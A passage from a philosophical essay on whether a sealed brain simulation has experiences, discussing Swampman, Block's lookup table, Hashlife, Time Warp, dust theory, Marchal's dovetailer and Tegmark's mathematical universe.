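In a reply to Lerchner, Alex Bogdan objects to the step from concepts to experience. He says that Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already required consciousness, which risks settling the question by definition. Lerchner does consider computer programs that sort unlabelled data into groups, but he answers that such a program finds only a dense region in a space of numbers, which isn't a concept because no experience of red is behind it. If Lerchner uses "concept" in this demanding sense, step 3 becomes doubtful, because a process might divide physical conditions into a finite set of symbols without having any concepts.

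Living cells seem to do this. DNA contains four kinds of chemical unit, which cells translate in groups of three. There are 64 possible groups but only 20 standard amino acids, and cells often treat chemically different groups as equivalent by translating them into the same amino acid. Four groups specify glycine, for example. The code could have been different, and biologists have engineered cells in which some groups specify other amino acids. Cells were making the same protein from different groups billions of years before there were biologists. This counts against an objection Lerchner could make, that biologists supply the symbols and the cell contains only chemistry.

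### Where the interpreting stops

The mapmaker might also be a physical process in the brain. If so, a sufficiently detailed copy of the brain would include a copy of the mapmaker and wouldn't need one outside.

Lerchner argues that the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters its continuous surroundings into discrete states, and not a little reader inside the head. This avoids a regress in which every mapmaker needs another to divide up its own brain. But it also means that a physical process can produce the right kind of states without anyone interpreting it, so Lerchner has to explain why metabolism can do this and a circuit can't. Lerchner answers that experience consists in particular physical processes, and that simulating them no more produces experience than simulating photosynthesis produces glucose. That may be true, but computationalists think a mind is more like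 a sum than like glucose, and a simulated calculator really does add. The premises about symbols don't show which comparison is right.

Computationalists face a regress only if they accept that every computation needs an interpreter. A computing brain would then need an interpreter, whose own brain would need another, and so on. They can avoid this by saying that a switch affects the next switch whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle doesn't face a regress either, because he thinks that a person who consciously follows rules is really computing, even without an outside observer. Everyone in this dispute therefore accepts that something works without being interpreted. They disagree about whether a circuit is enough or a living body or conscious brain is needed.

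### Programs without programmers

Even if a program needs no reader, something has to explain how anything so elaborate came to exist. For brains, the explanation is mostly natural selection. A frog's eye contains cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, and these cells help to trigger a strike with the tongue. Suppose some of the frog's ancestors happened to have slightly better wiring for this. They caught more flies and left more offspring, many of which inherited the wiring. After many generations of small changes, frogs had a mechanism that follows something like the rule "if a small dark thing moves there, strike there", although nobody had written it.

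Natural selection may also give the parts of such a mechanism a purpose. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan and others, a trait's purpose depends on which of its past effects explain why it spread or survived. A heart is for pumping, not for making noises, because pumping kept earlier animals alive. If the frog's cells are similarly for detecting food, the frog makes a mistake when it strikes at a metal pellet. Searle's wall has no such history, so nothing its molecules do could count as a mistake. This also answers part of Searle's complaint about explanation. The frog has its wiring because of what similar wiring did for its ancestors, and that history explains its behaviour much as a programmer's intention would.

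Selection doesn't make meanings very precise. In a pond, most small, dark, moving things are flies, and flies are food. Frogs whose cells detected small, dark, moving things, flies or food would have done about equally well, so it is hard to say which of the three the cells are for detecting. Having a purpose also doesn't guarantee having experiences. Bishop and Nasuto think that nothing can matter to a system unless it maintains itself and has a stake in its own survival. They cite a robot that was controlled by a culture of living rat neurons and showed no evidence of agency or understanding. But a computationalist wouldn't expect a small culture without the organisation of a brain to have a mind either, so this result gives little reason to prefer Bishop and Nasuto's view to computationalism.

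Learning can change a program within a lifetime. A child who touches a hot stove avoids it afterwards because the pain changed connections in the child's brain. Artificial neural networks learn too. Engineers write a procedure for adjusting the network's numbers, but they don't write the program that results. *Representation in large language models* (2025) finds it highly implausible, in the cases it discusses, that language models are just tables of stored answers. It points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12.

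The copied brain in the sealed box got its program from evolution and the patient's life, and the builders only transcribed it. If a copy keeps the purpose of its original, as a heart does when an animal inherits it, then even though the box contains no tooth, the state that signalled damage to the patient's tooth still has the purpose of signalling that damage.

### A duplicate with no history

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree's molecules rearrange into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman would mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

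It is easier to accept that Swampman lacks some mental states than others. Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding, because it wasn't there, and it can't recognise friends it has never met. But suppose it burns its hand, its nerves fire as Davidson's would have, and it screams and pulls its hand away. If pain requires states with an evolutionary purpose, Swampman feels no pain, because its nerves aren't copies of anything that helped an ancestor survive. Whether a burn hurts now would then depend on events millions of years ago that left no trace distinguishing Swampman from Davidson. Pelczar raised a similar objection to Lewis, whose view made pain depend on a population of other people instead of on ancestors.

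A defender of the historical view could say that Swampman's states gain purposes as it learns. After a month of avoiding stoves, it would have a history of its own. Words could plausibly gain meaning gradually in this way, but it is much less plausible that burns would come to hurt over several weeks while Swampman's screams stayed the same.

The same coincidence could occur in a computer if somebody filled the memory of a second sealed box by tossing coins and the result happened to match the copied brain exactly. The chance of getting a given pattern in a memory of 1,000 bits is about one in 10³⁰¹, and a brain would need vastly more bits. So the match will never happen, but imagining it is a useful test of whether a mind's history matters. When both boxes run, they go through the same physical events, and their parts would respond in the same way to any disturbance. Someone who thinks that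 a mind needs the right history has to say that only the first box can have a toothache.

The second box is so improbable that we have good reason to expect every actual mind to have a history of evolution, learning or copying, but this gives us no reason to think that the history is part of the mind. Engineers design practically all bridges, but a bridge carries traffic because of how its parts are arranged now.

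### A table of every conversation

The giant lookup table is a harder case, because its history seems to be what is wrong with it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

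The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The only intelligence it shows is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliant moves are not evidence that the person copying them is good at chess.

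Block estimates the size of the list. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and he supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations. Block also describes a more economical version, a branching tree with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, so the last round needs 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Even the first round needs 10¹⁵, which would take one programmer about 30 million years at a reply per second. Five rounds need about 10⁷⁵ replies. Six need 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

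*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for a conversation of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, which needs a table of 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. The paper proposes measuring intelligence by dividing the logarithm of the number of cases a system can handle by the system's size in bits. The table scores about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, and this score doesn't depend on who made it. But the measure can't be quite right, because adding a library of useless text to an intelligent program would lower its score without making it less intelligent.

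Block's machine couldn't exist, but he needs only an imaginary counterexample to attack the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. One possible sign is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished it. Block answers that an intelligent person might also know nothing of recent events, like Robinson Crusoe on his island.

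### Where did the table come from?

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a giant lookup table (GLUT) matching a human brain's responses is so improbable that we need an explanation of how it came to exist. We can't simply assume it exists, any more than we can assume there is a chocolate cake in the asteroid belt.

The intelligence behind the table doesn't have to be the programmers', contrary to Block's conclusion. Block allows that they might work out the replies from a physiological theory of Aunt Bertha. They could do this by simulating her brain for every possible conversation, without being witty or even reading the replies. If computationalism is true, each simulation would contain a mind, so the jokes would come from these simulated minds, and the table would be a recording of their side of the conversations.

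Neither origin gives the table a mind of its own. If it prints "My tooth hurts", the sentence may be good evidence that a simulated aunt had a toothache while the programmers were compiling the answers. But it is no better evidence that the table is in pain than an old letter is that the paper is in pain. Concerns about cruelty therefore apply to how the programmers filled the table, not to searching it.

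Block says that we need a "partly etiological" notion of intelligent behaviour, meaning one that takes account of how the behaviour came about. This could refer to the processing that produces a reply now or to the history of the machine. Block separates the two by noting that the machine's list of conversations could logically come into existence by itself, with no programmers. Nobody would then have written its clever puns, but the machine would still only be searching a list, and there would be no more reason to call it intelligent than before. It would still lack the rich processing that Block thinks intelligence requires.

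Swampman is the opposite case, since it has no history but its brain does everything that a normal brain does. The right history can't make up for the table's lack of processing. Some mental states do depend on the past, such as remembering a wedding or knowing an old friend. But pain, and probably intelligence, seems to depend on present processing rather than history.

This doesn't guarantee that the copied brain in the box has a mind. Block also doubts that a machine would be intelligent if it imitated someone by calculating the path of every particle in their body. He says that when the person did philosophy, the machine would only be calculating paths. A computationalist can reply that the parts of such a simulation affect one another much as the parts of the person do, which isn't true of entries in a table. Still, Block's doubt is about what the machine is doing, so a better history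 wouldn't remove that doubt.

History is more useful as evidence. Block notes that we ordinarily judge a system's intelligence by how it responds, but nobody can question a sealed box. If we know that its builders copied the brain of a waking patient and set the copy running, we know roughly how the box's parts affect one another, whereas if they filled it with a recording, we know that the parts don't affect one another. Without a record of how the box was made, someone who found it would have to open it and work out what was happening inside.

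## Whether a computation needs anything to run it

Opening the box would settle whether it contains a simulation or a recording only if what happens inside matters. Some computationalists doubt that anything has to happen there. The starting state and the rules determine what state the copied brain reaches after a million steps, even if nobody ever builds the box. If a mind depends only on the abstract computation, it is unclear what running that computation adds.

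*Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* addresses the question by describing increasingly strange ways to simulate a world. Regehr starts with a program that stores every part of the world and applies the rules to each part at every step, then replaces it with faster programs.

### Looking up the future

After discussing a version optimised by a compiler, Regehr turns to Hashlife, a method for running the Game of Life. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) explains how it works. A cell affects only its neighbours at each tick, so a block of 4 × 4 cells determines its own central 2 × 2 cells one tick later, whatever surrounds it. An 8 × 8 block determines its central 4 × 4 cells two ticks later, and a 1,024 × 1,024 block determines its central 512 × 512 cells 256 ticks later. Hashlife stores each result and reuses it if the same block appears again. It applies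 the rules of Life only to 4 × 4 blocks, and works out the future centre of each larger block by combining thirteen smaller results.

There are only 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible 4 × 4 blocks. If Hashlife never discards a result, it applies the rules to each block at most once, however long the game lasts. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes using the method to run patterns for trillions of ticks.

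Regehr thinks that beings in the grid couldn't notice the change, because the rules of their world stay the same. One commenter doubts that Hashlife simulates Life, because it skips steps. But looking up small results seems compatible with simulating Life. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper is still multiplying, even if they remember that 7 × 6 is 42 instead of counting it out.

Larger repetitions are harder to judge. Suppose the grid contains two identical sealed houses, far apart, with identical people inside. Hashlife could compute an hour in the first house and reuse the record for the second. A computationalist could say that this hour of experience occurs once, because the program computes it once. Chalmers's definition doesn't clearly settle the question, because it requires each cell to have its own region of the machine, while Hashlife keeps one record of a block that may appear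 in many places.

### An injury that happens twice

Time Warp is a method for dividing a simulation among many processors. *Virtual Time*, by Jefferson, describes how each part of the simulated world has its own clock and sends the other parts messages marked with the time at which they should take effect. No part waits for slower ones, so a message can arrive late. In Jefferson's example, a part whose clock reads 162 receives a message for time 135. When this happens, the receiving part returns to an earlier saved state and starts again from there. It also sends "antimessages", which cancel the messages it should not have sent and may force other parts to go back too.

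Suppose this part simulates a kitchen where a cook burned a hand at time 150. If the late message is a warning shouted from the next room, the cook hears it on the second run and avoids the stove, so the final history contains no burn. If the message is distant birdsong, the cook may burn the same hand again. Regehr asks whether pain in a discarded run counts as real.

Fujimoto notes in a set of lecture slides that if a simulation handles each part's events in order of their marked times, it gives exactly the same results as one run on a single processor. But the results don't include the discarded runs. During the first burn, the processor does the same work whether or not a late message is on its way. Jefferson's system treats the burn as final once no message can arrive that would undo it. The system uses this to decide when it can safely release output and delete old states, and a sealed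 simulation has no output to release. So if the burn hurts in a run that the system keeps, it should also hurt in one that the system discards, just as torture has still happened even if a reversible computer later undoes it.

### Jumping to the end

Regehr also considers a simulated universe that provably runs down to a known final state, such as an evenly lukewarm gas. The simulator could replace the starting state with the final one in a single step. Regehr thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree, so either Hashlife doesn't produce self-aware beings or there is no need to run a simulation at all.

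The difference is larger than that, because Hashlife can show any tick someone asks to see, whereas the jump leaves no way to see what happened in between, as the commenter who doubts Hashlife points out. The jump is also possible only because the gas ends up the same whatever anyone did. If the final state had to include an old woman's memories of her childhood, the simulator would almost certainly have to work out the childhood first.

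A computationalist can therefore say that the simulated lives occur as long as something in the machine computes how each stage depends on earlier ones. Hashlife does this, at least the first time, and the jump doesn't. There may be no exact point between the two at which the lives stop occurring. Regehr compares the problem to the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. But a single grain still isn't a heap, so the lack of an exact point doesn't show that the lives occur in the jump.

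### A tape that nobody reads

Suppose a simulation runs to the end and records every state on a tape. Someone then destroys the machine, and nobody ever reads the tape. If the simulation contained a mind, the mind had its experiences during the run. *The conscious tape* discusses whether the tape is conscious too. If consciousness is what a computation produces, and the tape holds everything the computation produced, it seems the tape must be conscious. One commenter accepts this for a tape that records every step. Another says that a complete trace of a program isn't the program, but would accept that a machine replaying the tape is conscious.

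In a blog post about Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Domenic argues step by step that a simulated mind doesn't need anything to run it. A simulation of Domenic's brain is a series of very long numbers, one for each state of the computer's memory. A simpler program could load the same numbers from a disk. A person could write them on paper, or write only the first number, since the rules determine the rest. Domenic then argues that nobody needs to write anything, because the numbers exist anyway. Domenic finds no step at which the experience would stop, and concludes that minds are part of a timeless mathematical structure.

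A computationalist can reject the first step, from the processor to the disk. Domenic says that the simulated person can't tell which of the two the numbers came from, but this assumes that loading them from the disk produces a person. As with any recording, changing one number on the disk wouldn't change the next. Someone who agrees with Hardcastle that a recording has experiences can instead reject the step to paper, because nothing happens on the paper.

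### Minds made of dust

In *Permutation City* (1994), the character Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself out of order. The computer jumps ten seconds ahead, then computes the states in between in reverse order, but the copy feels the seconds pass normally. Durham concludes that it doesn't matter when or where the states of a mind occur. They could be scattered through space and time like dust, and the mind would still experience them in order. According to this *dust theory*, nobody has to run anything, because the universe already contains enough dust for every possible mind.

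In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers, Egan admits that the experiment proves nothing, because the copy would end up in the same state, with the same memories, whatever it had experienced on the way. It would also almost certainly be impossible to compute a later state without computing the ones in between. Egan suggests that the computer could first compute the states in order, in a disguised form, and then produce the undisguised ones in a scrambled order. But the copy's experience might then come from that first run.

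The premise to reject is that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. Egan calls this premise the whole point of the theory. Even someone who thinks causes are just regular patterns can distinguish a brain from dust, since neurons repeatedly affect one another in the same ways, while the grains of dust match a mind only because somebody picked out the right ones. The web page *Dust* objects that the rule for picking them would have to contain all the information in the mind. With a complicated enough rule, a single 0 and a single 1 would be enough to represent every mind. The page quotes a parody in which Egan gives readers a dictionary instead of writing novels, since it already contains all the words.

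A commenter on the LessWrong post *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* adds that the shortest moment people experience seems to last between 0.025 and 0.25 seconds. A brain might need millions of small events to produce such a moment. If so, a single state would be too brief to contain any experience.

### The program that runs every program

Marchal, who devised the argument about filming a brain, has a more systematic case against the need for a physical run. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, makes three assumptions:

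- A person could survive, without noticing any difference, if a doctor replaced their brain with a suitable digital one.
- All universal computers can compute the same functions.
- Statements of arithmetic are true or false independently of people and of the physical universe.

Marchal then describes a program that runs all programs, which he calls the *universal dovetailer*. It does one step of the first program, then a step of the second, another of the first, and so on, regularly adding new programs and returning to the old ones, so that every step of every program is eventually run. It can't run the programs one after another, because some never stop and no general method can identify all of those.

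If this program ran forever, it would go through every state of a person's digital brain infinitely many times. Marchal argues that if a machine copied someone to both Washington and Moscow, that person couldn't predict which city they would find themselves in. Delaying one copy or simulating the cities wouldn't help. By the same reasoning, what a person experiences next depends on all the dovetailer's runs that contain their present state. The laws of physics would then be statistics about these runs.

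Marchal's last step is meant to make irrelevant the objection that the physical universe may be too small to run the dovetailer for long enough. He uses the film argument and Maudlin's similar one to conclude that experience doesn't depend on physical activity. What the dovetailer would do at each step is a truth of arithmetic, and he thinks such truths are enough for experience.

The best place to reject this argument is its last step. Maudlin used much the same reasoning to reject computationalism, while Marchal keeps computationalism and gives up the physical basis of experience. Anyone with a good answer to Maudlin can keep both computationalism and the physical basis. Marchal's third assumption is also only that there are truths about what programs would do, which doesn't imply that those truths contain experiences. And a patient who agrees to a digital brain presumably assumes that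 it will be switched on, so their agreement doesn't imply that a computation can produce experience without being run.

### Every mathematical structure

Max Tegmark reaches a similar conclusion from physics in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007). He proposes that every mathematical structure exists physically, and that our universe is one of them. A structure is a set of things with precisely defined relations between them. A computer simulation is such a structure, because its program is a function that turns each state of the memory into the next.

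Tegmark argues that a simulation doesn't need to run. Physicists can describe the universe as a four-dimensional whole, with time as one of its dimensions, so a computer could store its entire history without working it out step by step. The storage format shouldn't matter to the inhabitants, and the laws of physics would allow so much compression that the history might fit on a memory stick. Tegmark thinks it would be absurd if the stick's existence affected whether the world it described was real, and he holds that this world exists with or without the stick.

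One can agree about the stick but draw the opposite conclusion, that describing a world doesn't make it real and this one may not exist at all. *The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) adds that a string of bits has meaning only in a particular language, and that the string "0" could describe any universe in a suitable one. The four-dimensional view doesn't make a record equivalent to a world either, because a flame in a four-dimensional kitchen still heats a pan, while in a stored record of the kitchen the numbers for the flame don't affect the numbers for the pan.

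Tegmark's argument assumes that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same. He defends this assumption by asking why only some equations should have a universe. This is a good question, but computationalism doesn't require Tegmark's answer, so a computationalist can leave the question open.

### Causes, order and cruelty

One objection to all three views is that a mathematical truth, such as the fact that seven is prime, doesn't cause anything. Tegmark can reply that causes are relations inside a structure, so a mathematical world has its own causes. But this doesn't settle what is happening in a particular place. A commenter on Regehr's post imagines punching him and asking whether it hurt. Saying that every possible painful punch exists somewhere in the multiverse wouldn't answer the question. Similarly, even if the copied brain's toothache exists somewhere in mathematics,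 we still don't know whether running this box produces one.

Another objection is that experience is too orderly. Egan points out that a mind could exist in a much messier world than ours. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a lawful universe by billions to one. He considers the order we experience strong evidence against the dust theory in its pure form.

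A possible defense of Marchal's version uses Standish's weighting, which gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program with 20 extra bits counts for about a millionth as much. If making an orderly world suddenly dissolve takes extra instructions, worlds that dissolve would be rare. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (Mueller 2017) starts from a first-person perspective and uses related mathematics to derive something like an external world with simple laws. Both attempts to explain order need assumptions about how to weight the possibilities, and Tegmark acknowledges that the weighting problem is unsolved. *And the math will set you free* (2015) argues that Tegmark's hypothesis predicts only that our universe is complex enough to simulate minds like ours.

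These views also remove the most obvious reason to avoid running a simulation of someone in agony, or to stop one already running. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepts much of this in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998). He holds that a clock simulates any world we like if we have a book that lists what each tick stands for, and that even the clock is unnecessary. In his view, minds exist as abstract relations, and computers only let us look at them. He infers that someone who creates a detailed simulation of people in pain isn't necessarily more wicked than a novelist whose characters suffer, because the suffering exists anyway. He says the same of a sealed physical enclosure with people in it.

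Moravec thinks cruelty still matters because it can harm the cruel person's own future, for example if it warps their mind or if the victim escapes and takes revenge. This explanation leaves out the victim's pain, which is the main reason not to torture anyone. It also implies that a jailer who tortures a prisoner in a soundproof cellar and later forgets it may have done nothing worse than play a violent video game. A theory with this consequence for ordinary people needs much stronger support than the arguments above provide.

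A commenter under *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* suggests that running a simulation still matters because it increases the number of worlds that contain the experience. Tegmark similarly asks whether running a simulated world could make it exist "more". If so, there would be a reason not to simulate torture. But then the physical run would affect how much suffering there is, which these views were supposed to deny.

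### What running adds

On the usual computationalist view, there is no mind unless something physical carries out the computation. Chalmers's view that mental properties depend on causal organisation can explain why. A computation only specifies that organisation, and if nothing runs the program, the causes and effects it specifies don't occur.

The same distinction applies to arithmetic. Two plus three equalled five before there were any calculators, but a calculator's adding them is an event, which takes time and stops if someone cuts the power. A toothache also starts and stops, so it is more like the adding than like the sum. A computationalist who says only that the mind is a program can't explain a toothache this way, because the program is the same whether or not anything runs it.

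The explanation leaves open why some possible worlds are real and others aren't. But this gap isn't special to minds. We also can't explain why there is any rain at all, and we don't conclude from this that a weather forecast contains real rain.

### A universe with nothing outside it

Some scientists think the universe is a computation. Tegmark mentions proposals by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stephen Wolfram that the laws of physics correspond to an ordinary computation, and Seth Lloyd's suggestion that the universe is like a quantum computer that nobody designed.

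If everything physical is a computation and every computation needs something physical to run it, then the universe needs hardware, which is itself a computation and needs more hardware, and so on. Tegmark avoids this regress by denying that a computation needs hardware. An ordinary computationalist can instead deny that the universe is a computation in this sense. Physical things change according to laws, and people can describe the changes as a function from one state to the next, but nothing has to run the universe, just as nothing has to run a river. Some of these changes, such as those in brains and computers, also carry out computations.

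If the universe includes everything there is, nothing outside it can supply input or read output. It is then a sealed process that contains all the pain anyone has ever felt, so a mind can exist within a sealed process. A critic could reply that people have inputs and outputs even if the universe as a whole doesn't, but a simulated brain in a simulated room has them too. The critic could say that simulated surroundings don't count, but that is an objection to simulation rather than to the lack of input and output, and it would apply equally if the computer were connected to the outside world.

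The universe is also a counterexample to the claim that a process can't matter if it has no effects outside itself. Nothing in the universe affects anything outside it, yet people's pain still matters.
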